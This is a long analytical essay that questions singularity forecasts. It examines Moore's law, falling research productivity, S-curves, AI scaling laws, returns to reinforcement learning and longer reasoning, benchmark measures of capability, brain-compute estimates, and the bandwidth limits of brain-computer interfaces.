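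| Period | Yearly fall in desktop computer prices | Halving time according to Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

By these estimates, prices fell even faster in the late 1990s than the claim Tuomi was disputing implied. But the estimates are uncertain. He cites another study that found prices falling by only 17 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000, which gives a halving time of almost four years.

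Kurzweil answered Tuomi in 2003 by again defending price-performance as the right measure. He had argued in 2001 that a transistor count leaves out improvements in how designers use the transistors. Price-performance is a reasonable measure for forecasting computing power, and growth can still be roughly exponential when the doubling time is uneven. But the unevenness matters for determinism, because the pace changed with the market.

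Tuomi describes two periods when weak demand slowed chip development. Between 1965 and 1968, manufacturers could have made more complex chips than they did, but they could not think of products that would sell enough to repay the design costs. Calculators and memory chips ended that crisis. The second came in 1984, after customers had greatly overestimated how many chips they would need. Intel dismissed a third of its workforce and shut about a dozen factories. It had a leading design for a one-megabit memory chip, but making it would have required $400 million of new facilities, so Intel left the memory business. The speed of its processors did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982.

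Exponential growth by internal momentum alone would resemble a bank account at a fixed interest rate, where next year's balance depends only on this year's. Tuomi thinks the chip industry came unusually close to this for some decades, because personal computers, new software and then the Internet kept creating uses for whatever it produced. He also says that chip makers often ran ahead of what users wanted, which they could do because people outside the industry kept inventing things to do with the chips. The economist Arnold Kling is therefore a little too simple in reading him as saying that progress in computing is a response to demand.

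### A target that companies set themselves

Memory chips kept improving after Intel withdrew, because competitors carried on. Japanese companies had entered the market in the late 1970s with help from a research programme that their government partly funded. When American companies ran into trouble with the 64-kilobit memory chip, most of them reached the market almost two years after their Japanese competitors. Without that competition, this generation of chips might have come later. A company that fell behind the expected pace now lost its customers, and one that tried to jump ahead with difficult new methods also risked being late.

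The chip industry used the expected pace as a target. The historian Christophe Lécuyer has described how Moore and his colleagues used the law to plan research at Fairchild and Intel. In the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association turned it into a roadmap showing suppliers of materials and equipment what performance chip makers would need and when. The writer Kevin Kelly quotes people in the industry on this in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his website, The Technium. Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and Mead, who had named it, said it was about human belief and not physics. Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Laboratories described managers who told researchers to double performance in 18 months or lose their jobs.

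Tuomi rejects this explanation too, arguing that an industry that strayed so far from the law can't have been following it closely. But the two accounts are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a roadmap can coordinate thousands of suppliers without making every product arrive on time.

Kelly makes a better objection, that if belief were enough, investors could make any technology improve exponentially by agreeing that it would. He points out that solar panels and batteries had improved only slowly, although everyone would have welcomed faster progress. This example is weaker now, because both have become about 90 per cent cheaper since he wrote around 2009. But he also notes that some trends began before anyone could have aimed for them. Hard disks, for example, had been improving exponentially since 1956, long before anyone named the trend.

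He himself thinks the direction of progress is inevitable, because smaller circuits are faster and cheaper, but that the rate depends on money and institutions. The hard disk illustrates both points. IBM improved storage density by about 25 per cent a year until 1991, a pace that protected its profits. Smaller competitors were improving faster, so IBM raised its target to 60 per cent, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100 per cent a year. In telecommunications, the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until the American market opened to competition in about 1993. Afterwards, with optical fibre also in place, it halved every 12 months.

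Kelly's version of inevitability gives little support to predictions that set a date for the singularity. He allows that computing power might double every month or every decade, depending on the society. At one doubling per decade, Kurzweil's billionfold increase would take 300 years.

### What each doubling costs

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research Moore's law has required in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up the research spending of semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers. For companies with many kinds of products, they used patents to estimate the share spent on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could employ.

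The number of researchers working on chips rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s. On average, research productivity fell by almost 7 per cent a year and halved every ten years.

A simple calculation shows what this means for the future. The 43 years contain 21.5 doublings, and 18 is about 1.14 multiplied by itself 21.5 times, so each doubling took 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. Suppose that this continues, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress:

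| Growth in the number of researchers | Effect on chip density |
|---|---|
| 7% a year, as in the past | Doubles every two years |
| 1% a year | Slows to one doubling about every 13 years |
| None | Each doubling takes 14% longer than the last |

With a constant number of researchers, ten doublings would take about 40 years instead of 20, and thirty would take more than 700. Progress would not stop, but it would no longer be exponential. The number of human researchers can't grow by 7 per cent a year indefinitely, because the chip industry would eventually run out of people to hire. (Machines that do the research could change this.)

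The measure is imperfect. Semiconductor research aims not only at density but also at lower power consumption, new kinds of chips and more reliable products. Competing companies also repeat each other's work, and a cut that removed only duplicate projects might do little harm. Even if research grew because the market grew, 18 times as many researchers should have made density grow much faster, but it did not, so the problems must have become harder unless nearly all of the extra work was duplication.

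The finding is starker now that density growth has slowed, to about a fifth of the old rate on TSMC's roadmap. If the industry employs at least as many researchers as in 2014, each researcher now contributes about one ninetieth as much to density growth as one did in the early 1970s. This estimate is rough because it compares one company's logic circuits with an industry average.

### Exponentials and S-curves

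Rising research costs slow a trend down gradually. The physicist Theodore Modis, a critic of the singularity, argues that there is also a ceiling. In his view, exponential growth in nature and technology is the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The usual formula is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the quantity reaches half of K. At any moment, the quantity grows at the rate r × (1 − N/K). At 1 per cent of the ceiling it still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling at 90 per cent of that rate. Measurements from this early stage fit an exponential almost perfectly, so they reveal very little about where the ceiling is. The end then comes quickly. If the quantity doubled every two years at first, it goes from a tenth of its ceiling to nine tenths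 in less than 13 years.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a series of S-curves can continue the exponential if each rises higher than the last. Kelly shows in The Technium that hard disks did something like this, with several overlapping shorter trends making up the long one. But if computing power is to double every two years and each technology lasts for twenty, every new technology must raise the ceiling about a thousandfold and arrive on schedule. Five or fewer changes of technology are a small sample from which to conclude that this will always happen.

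A technological trend can stall in ordinary use for lack of a market, even when better technology exists, as happened with the speed of air travel. In 1953, the US Air Force plotted the speed record for aircraft, which had risen from 6.8 kilometres per hour in 1903 to 1,215. The curve implied that a vehicle could reach orbital speed within four years. Hardly anyone believed this, but in 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The forecast was right because rockets took over from jets. Yet nearly all airliners still fly below the speed of sound, since few passengers would pay to go faster.

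Kelly also observes that people change what they measure. Once cameras had enough pixels, buyers began to care about performance in poor light, which started a new curve. He concludes that Moore's law, suitably redefined, will never end. He may be right, but if the trend continues only because its measure changes, we can't use it to predict when computing power will reach a given level.

### If funding or demand falls

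Under strict determinism, companies would buy fewer chips if spending fell, but each new generation would still arrive on time and improve as much as before. The slump of the 1980s partly fits this view, since memory chips kept improving after Intel gave up on them. But they improved because Japanese companies kept investing, so the slump is weak evidence about what would happen if the whole industry cut back.

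Kurzweil's theory predicts slower growth at first, since less money would go to research, followed by a recovery when a new technology took over. It does not specify how long the interruption could last. Tuomi's account also allows a recovery, but only if somebody invents a new use for the chips.

If Moore's law is a self-fulfilling target, the budget cut could slow progress more than the lost money alone would. Companies keep to the schedule because they expect their competitors to, so once they all expect a delay, none has much reason to hurry. Kelly thinks a single ambitious company could restart the race, but that was easier when a new factory cost much less than the $2 billion Intel announced for one in 2002.

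The research-cost figures of Bloom and his colleagues lead to the most definite prediction. With half as many researchers, the next doubling would take at least twice as long, and even with a constant number, progress would slow a little more each year. In Modis's view, money matters less as a technology nears its ceiling, and progress would fade even with generous funding.

The past few years give some support to both views. Growth in chip density has slowed while sales of AI chips soared, so a lack of customers can't explain the slowdown. Supercomputers are a better test of falling demand. Denning (2017) notes that their speed depends on at least eight technologies besides chips, and that the group that ranks the fastest machines thought growth in their speed might be slowing because the market for them was slowing too.

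## How much capability does more computing power buy?

More computing power has made systems better at tasks as different as playing chess, forecasting the weather and writing programs. But steady improvement has usually taken exponential growth in computing, so if that growth slowed, progress would probably slow too. It is hard to tell exactly how much the added computing power helped, because the answer depends on how researchers measure capability and because software improved in the same years.

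### Scaling laws

A language model predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the predictions improve. Researchers measure the remaining error as the model's loss. Some of it is irreducible, since nobody could guess every next word correctly. The rest falls as a power of the training compute:

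reducible error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Under such a law, multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws in 2020 and recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected them in 2022, finding that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's test models and to parameters his group had left out of the count.

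Halving the reducible error takes about 91 times as much training compute, according to Hoffmann's published exponents. In his formula, one part of that error is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.34, and the other to the amount of text raised to the power 0.28. Halving the first part therefore takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times text, so the two factors multiply to about 91.

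| Growth in training compute | Time to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|
| 5× a year, as since 2020 | 2.8 years |
| 1.49× a year, a fixed budget at recent price-performance | 11 years |
| 1.41× a year, the pace of Moore's law | 13 years |

Halving the error again takes another 91-fold increase in compute, so cutting it to a quarter requires about 8,300 times the original compute. Developers would also have to find about 140 times as much text.

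However, loss measures how well a model predicts, and halving the reducible error doesn't necessarily halve the number of wrong answers on an exam. Researchers have to test models on actual tasks to find out what additional computing power achieves in practice.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of system performance and computing use in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the improvement that accompanies a tenfold increase in computing power.

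| Field | Data points | Improvement with 10× computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

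Elo points rate players by their results against each other. In each field, every equal gain in performance required multiplying computing power by the same factor. Thompson and colleagues also fitted their data to a power law, the relationship economists usually assume between input and output. The exponents were very low, from 0.02 to 0.11.

Looking further ahead in chess takes much more computing because the possible moves multiply. If each player has ten options at every turn, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. In weather forecasting, computers divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing.

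Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of American three-day temperature forecasts almost halved, from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F. Over the same period, the forecasters' computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year, or roughly a hundred-million-fold in total. Moore's law kept this growth affordable. Without cheaper computing, spending would have had to grow nearly as fast as computing power.

Oil exploration needed more computing partly because companies drill the easiest sites first, which leaves harder ones for later. With the same amount of computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. BP increased its computing by 70 per cent a year, which would have recovered about 10 of those points.

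The shares in the table probably overstate computing's contribution. Programs improved in the same years as computers, and a fitted line cannot separate two causes that rise together. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their shares include the software changes needed to use more computing. For chess, they cite a test suggesting that a modern program would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, although Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer. Software therefore contributed far more to chess than the 12 per cent of variation that computing leaves unexplained.

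The researchers have better evidence that computing causes some of the improvement. Weather services test a new method by running it for longer than a real forecast would allow, and they buy faster computers if the results improve. These tests don't show what share of past progress came from computing, though. The protein figure is especially weak, because only five systems in about 200 papers had usable data. The oil figure comes from a single company, after the researchers excluded three others for lack of good data.

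### Practice and longer reasoning

Language model developers now use computing in two further ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other is longer reasoning, in which a model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. These steps increase the inference compute for each question, which is the computing a finished model uses to produce its answer.

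The returns to reinforcement learning level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to study how success at mathematical problems rises with training. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, reaching 90 per cent of the possible gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99 per cent takes 99 times C_mid.

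Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling was only 61 per cent of the problems, so progress didn't slow just because the model was running out of problems to solve. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model had raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and larger models had higher ceilings. A developer can therefore raise the ceiling, but only by finding a better method or training a larger model.

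*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the returns to reinforcement learning with those to longer reasoning, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Giving a model 100 times as much inference compute typically raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

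He then estimated how much compute would have to grow to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had required about 100 times as much compute for pre-training (the initial training on text). Earlier studies suggest that inference compute would have to grow about a thousandfold. Reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold, because it needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same improvement.

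Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because developers had used so little of it. If it accounts for 1 per cent of the cost of training, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were near that point, and that perhaps one or two more cheap improvements remained. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

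Ord's ratios are rough, because he read them off a few charts from one company, and Khatri and colleagues found that better methods improve the return considerably. But his distinction between training and inference matters for the singularity argument. In his view, longer reasoning gives a model more time to solve a problem but does not make it more intelligent.

It is also unclear how much new ability a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 48,000 mathematical problems and compared them with the originals. Most often, especially in mathematics, training increased the number of problems a model solved on its first attempt but reduced the number it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases, the model became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but the range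 of problems it could solve at all shrank.

Reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can do in some cases, but often it only reduces the number of attempts a model needs. On a task that one model could rarely do before training, its success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts. In a separate comparison, about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original's 16 answers to the same question, though more samples from the original might have included some of these strategies.

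### How the yardstick changes the answer

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks AI progress across many tasks. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The share of questions that the model answers correctly is then

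score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model scores 5 per cent if its capability is three units below the benchmark's difficulty, 50 per cent if the two are equal, and 95 per cent if it is three units above. Steady progress in capability therefore produces scores on any one benchmark that stay low, rise quickly, and then level off. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

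According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on the capability index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Training compute grew fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 20 points. That is the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). If this relationship is stable, capability on this scale rises with the logarithm of compute.

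The research organisation METR instead records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of this time horizon rises almost linearly with their capability score. Capability had grown by 0.55 of their original units a year, which corresponds to the time horizon growing 7.6-fold a year, or doubling about every four months, and this is faster than training compute grew.

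The same progress therefore suggests diminishing returns to computing on one scale and increasing returns on the other. Returns in chess also depend on the scale. A 400-point Elo advantage means tenfold odds (in expected score), so 242 points multiply the odds by about four. A player's rating rises with the logarithm of computing, while the odds rise as a power of it.

| Measure | Change that went with 10× computing | Apparent relationship |
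|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | +20 points | Logarithmic |
| METR's time horizon | 18× | Power law, exponent 1.26 |
| Chess rating | +242 Elo points | Logarithmic |
| Odds in chess | 4× | Power law, exponent 0.6 |

None of these is a natural unit of intelligence. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points. A ten-point difference has no meaning apart from the benchmarks and the formula. METR's horizon uses real hours, but a task that takes a person two hours is not necessarily twice as hard as a one-hour task.

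A simple model shows how the horizon can exaggerate small improvements. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a system makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, it completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 0.5 per cent, it completes a 138-step task equally often. Its reliability at each step has risen only from 99 to 99.5 per cent, but its horizon has doubled. The doubling is the useful measure for someone who wants to hand over a long project, but it doesn't show that the system has become twice as intelligent.

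The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The claim that intelligence will grow exponentially therefore means little until somebody specifies what is growing, such as the length of projects that machines can finish or the number of scientific problems they solve.

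A single score also hides differences between tasks. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found that progress had sped up on three, which mostly covered mathematics and programming. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

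The timing of that acceleration is evidence that training compute was not the only cause of progress. Training compute was already growing about fivefold a year before reasoning models appeared. The best scores on the index among models without long reasoning rose by only 6 points a year. A tenfold increase in compute therefore accompanied a gain of fewer than 9 points before reasoning models and 20 points after them. Epoch AI lists several changes that happened within a few months of one another, including more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Their effects are hard to separate, especially since Epoch AI has little information about the training compute of recent commercial models.

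Epoch AI also tested whether progress followed a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. On the three measures that had accelerated, two straight lines fit best overall, a shallower one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models. But several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. The data therefore don't establish runaway progress or rule out further acceleration.

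The slowdown that Ord's argument implies had not appeared in the index by mid-2026. Its highest score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. This does not refute him, because he allowed for one or two more improvements and the index does not show how much inference compute each model needed.

### The contribution of better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers express this as a gain in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the improvement in software. A new method that needs a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain.

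The best-known estimate for language models, from an earlier study led by Anson Ho, is a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for it by removing individual improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and the total stayed below 100-fold even with an allowance for others from the literature.

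They attribute most of the gap to improvements that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of leading models in 2023, they estimate that the improvements together increased compute efficiency 3,360-fold. The transformer and Hoffmann's correction to the scaling laws accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

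| Estimate | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Language models, 2012–2023, the earlier study | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| The same, if a later criticism of its method is right | about 2,200× | 2.0× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | under 100× | under 1.5× |

The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest model had about 29 million parameters. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that software improves at a steady pace regardless of compute. If the main benefit of a new design appears only in large models, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using more compute, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing.

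How much progress we should credit to hardware depends on which of these estimates is right. Suppose, roughly, that the Epoch index depends only on effective training compute. If software improves threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and each tenfold increase adds 12 points to the index. If software improves only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold, and each tenfold increase adds 16 points.

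| What continues | Index points a year if software improves 3× | If software improves 1.5× |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute as since 2020, with better software | 14 | 14 |
| Fixed budget at recent price-performance, with better software | 8 | 6 |
| Compute at the pace of Moore's law, with no better software | 1.8 | 2.4 |

On this calculation, Moore's law alone would have taken 10 to 13 years to produce the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took less than two and a half years. The fixed-budget figures may be too high if algorithmic gains depend on growing compute. All the figures ignore inference compute, which probably caused part of the recent rise. But even with large errors in the assumptions, Moore's law would account for only a small part of the present rate of progress.

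### Matching the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with the brain instead of measuring capability, but their estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of 200. Moravec estimated 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second. In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

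The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 FLOP/s was unlikely to be necessary.

An NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This is a quarter of the peak that NVIDIA reports for calculations that use shorter numbers and skip zeros.

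| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 20 |
| Carlsmith, probably more than enough | 10^21 | 1 million |

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At peak speed, that is enough for one brain at Carlsmith's highest estimate and for more than a million at his middle one. Real programs run well below peak speed, but the capacity would still be enough for many brains at the lower estimates.

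The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or 46 years of progress at the pace of Moore's law. The forecast date for human-level hardware therefore depends at least as much on the choice of estimate as on the growth rate.

If a machine matches the brain's speed but can't do something people can, a lack of raw speed is probably not the reason, but we may still not know how to write the program. Carlsmith's condition that the machine has the right software leaves that problem open, and the same condition applies to Moravec's estimate. For his retina figure, Moravec assumed an efficient robot vision program that engineers already had, but no corresponding program existed for the rest of the brain.

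Learning requires a separate comparison. At 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's middle figure, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Ord gives about 10^25 FLOP for pre-training a modern language model, ten times as much. If Carlsmith's figure is right, such a model has already used more computing to learn than a person does, and any human abilities it lacks must have another explanation. The model may learn less from each operation, or text may be a poor substitute for experience. The calculation also leaves out the head start that evolution gave the brain. If the brain's true figure is much higher, the model may need more compute.

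### Speed, intelligence and diminishing returns

Walsh objects that speed alone does not produce intelligence. He adapts Vinge's example of a dog's mind sped up, and says the dog would still be unlikely to play chess. People become intelligent partly through years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace these. Walsh still expects machines to surpass people eventually. In 2016 he thought this was 30 or 40 years away, but he argued that runaway growth need not follow.

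The example is convincing about running an unchanged mind faster, but training with more compute produces a different mind. A larger network that learns from more text can do things that a smaller one can't, however long it runs. More compute also lets a model get the kind of practice Walsh has in mind, for example by attempting thousands of mathematical problems during reinforcement learning. Walsh himself attributes the progress in speech and image recognition before 2016 largely to bigger networks and more data, which took more processing power.

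His objection applies more directly to longer reasoning, where the model stays the same and only gets more time. But more time can still make a system more capable. Chess programs, for example, beat the world champion largely by examining more positions. A system gains more from extra time if it can recognise a good answer when it finds one. A chess program can compare the positions it reaches, and a mathematical model can check some of its steps. A thousand years of thinking would not help a dog play chess, because it can't tell a good move from a bad one.

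Speed could also be enough for a singularity if the machine were already as capable as a good researcher. Running 100 times faster than a person, it would do a century's thinking in a year. People could not keep up with it, even if they were capable of each of its thoughts. The dog example doesn't apply to this case, because a dog lacks the necessary ability to begin with.

Walsh also argues that intelligence may show diminishing returns. If the first improvement to a system adds half its original intelligence, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches twice the starting level. He cites an argument from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that problems become harder as knowledge advances, so AI systems could improve exponentially and still make slow progress in understanding intelligence.

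Total gains can grow without limit even when returns diminish. If successive improvements add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no ceiling, but it grows very slowly, from about 2.9 after ten improvements to 7.5 after a thousand. Logarithmic returns to computing behave the same way.

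## Can computing power augment human minds?

Faster hardware improves chess programs and language models, but it does not speed up human brains. Computing power can enhance people only if they exchange information with a machine, either by using it as a tool or by connecting it to their brains. Either way, they still take in information and make decisions slowly.

### Engelbart's limited channels

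The engineer Douglas Engelbart described this problem in *Augmenting Human Intellect* in 1962. He wrote that a person affects the world essentially through what he can transmit through his "limited motor channels", and that the senses are limited too. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and find solutions. By this definition, a tool augments people if it helps them understand a problem sooner or better. A machine that solves the problem without helping its owner understand it meets only part of the definition.

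Vinge's intelligence amplification is the same idea with faster computers. Kurzweil goes further and expects people to connect their brains directly to the cloud, meaning distant data centres reached over a network. The best-known company working on such connections is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. It makes brain-computer interfaces, devices that read the activity of neurons and turn it into commands for a computer. Musk believes the technology could merge humans and machines, according to the journalist Ashlee Vance in *The Merge*.

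### How many neurons an interface can read

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has its own version of Moore's law. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that it had doubled every 7.4 years over five decades. Stevenson later revised the figure to six years, according to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), but his website tracking new recordings, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, treats recent large recordings as what the trend predicted.

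A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The next table shows how long it would take to become able to record all of them, depending on how many can be recorded at the start. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, so the top row applies to it if each electrode picks up one neuron.

| Neurons recorded now | Doublings needed | At 7 years each | At 6 years each | At Moore's pace of 2 years |
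|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4 | 185 years | 158 years | 53 years |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 161 years | 138 years | 46 years |
| 1 million | 16.4 | 115 years | 98 years | 33 years |

Between 2026 and 2045, the year of Kurzweil's Singularity, the number of neurons an interface can reach would grow only seven- to ninefold. Even from a generous start of 10,000 neurons, an interface would then reach only about one in a million of the brain's neurons. Better chips help process the signals, but they don't make it easier to place electrodes in living tissue.

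An interface may not need every neuron, though. Current implants can decode where a person wants to move a cursor from a tiny sample of the cells involved. The slow trend is therefore a bigger obstacle to Kurzweil's merged minds, in which the machine takes part in thinking generally, than to devices that read a few intentions. A merged mind would also need the machine to write to the brain, and the trend covers only reading from it.

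### Ten bits per second

Even a perfect interface could transmit information only as fast as its user produces it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They base this on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task.

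An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, which at five characters per word is ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The force of the keystrokes doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

Slow fingers could explain this low figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at perception. In one competition, players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second before he made any moves.

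| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

The highest rates in the table are about ten times the lowest, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rates also depend on how predictable researchers assume language is. If each character carries one bit, speech at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second, a third of the table's figure for speaking.

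The gap between thinking and the senses is much larger than this uncertainty. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. The brain therefore discards nearly everything that reaches it. Zheng and Meister cannot fully explain this, but they suspect that people think about one thing at a time because their brains evolved from those of early animals, which had to steer a single body through a single place.

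Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around this limit.

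One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). In a published version of the argument, Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski say that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system, as reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). This is a good reason to expect more than 10 bits per second from an implant that moves a robotic arm with many joints, but a weaker reason to expect faster thinking, because the low figure is best supported for deliberate thought.

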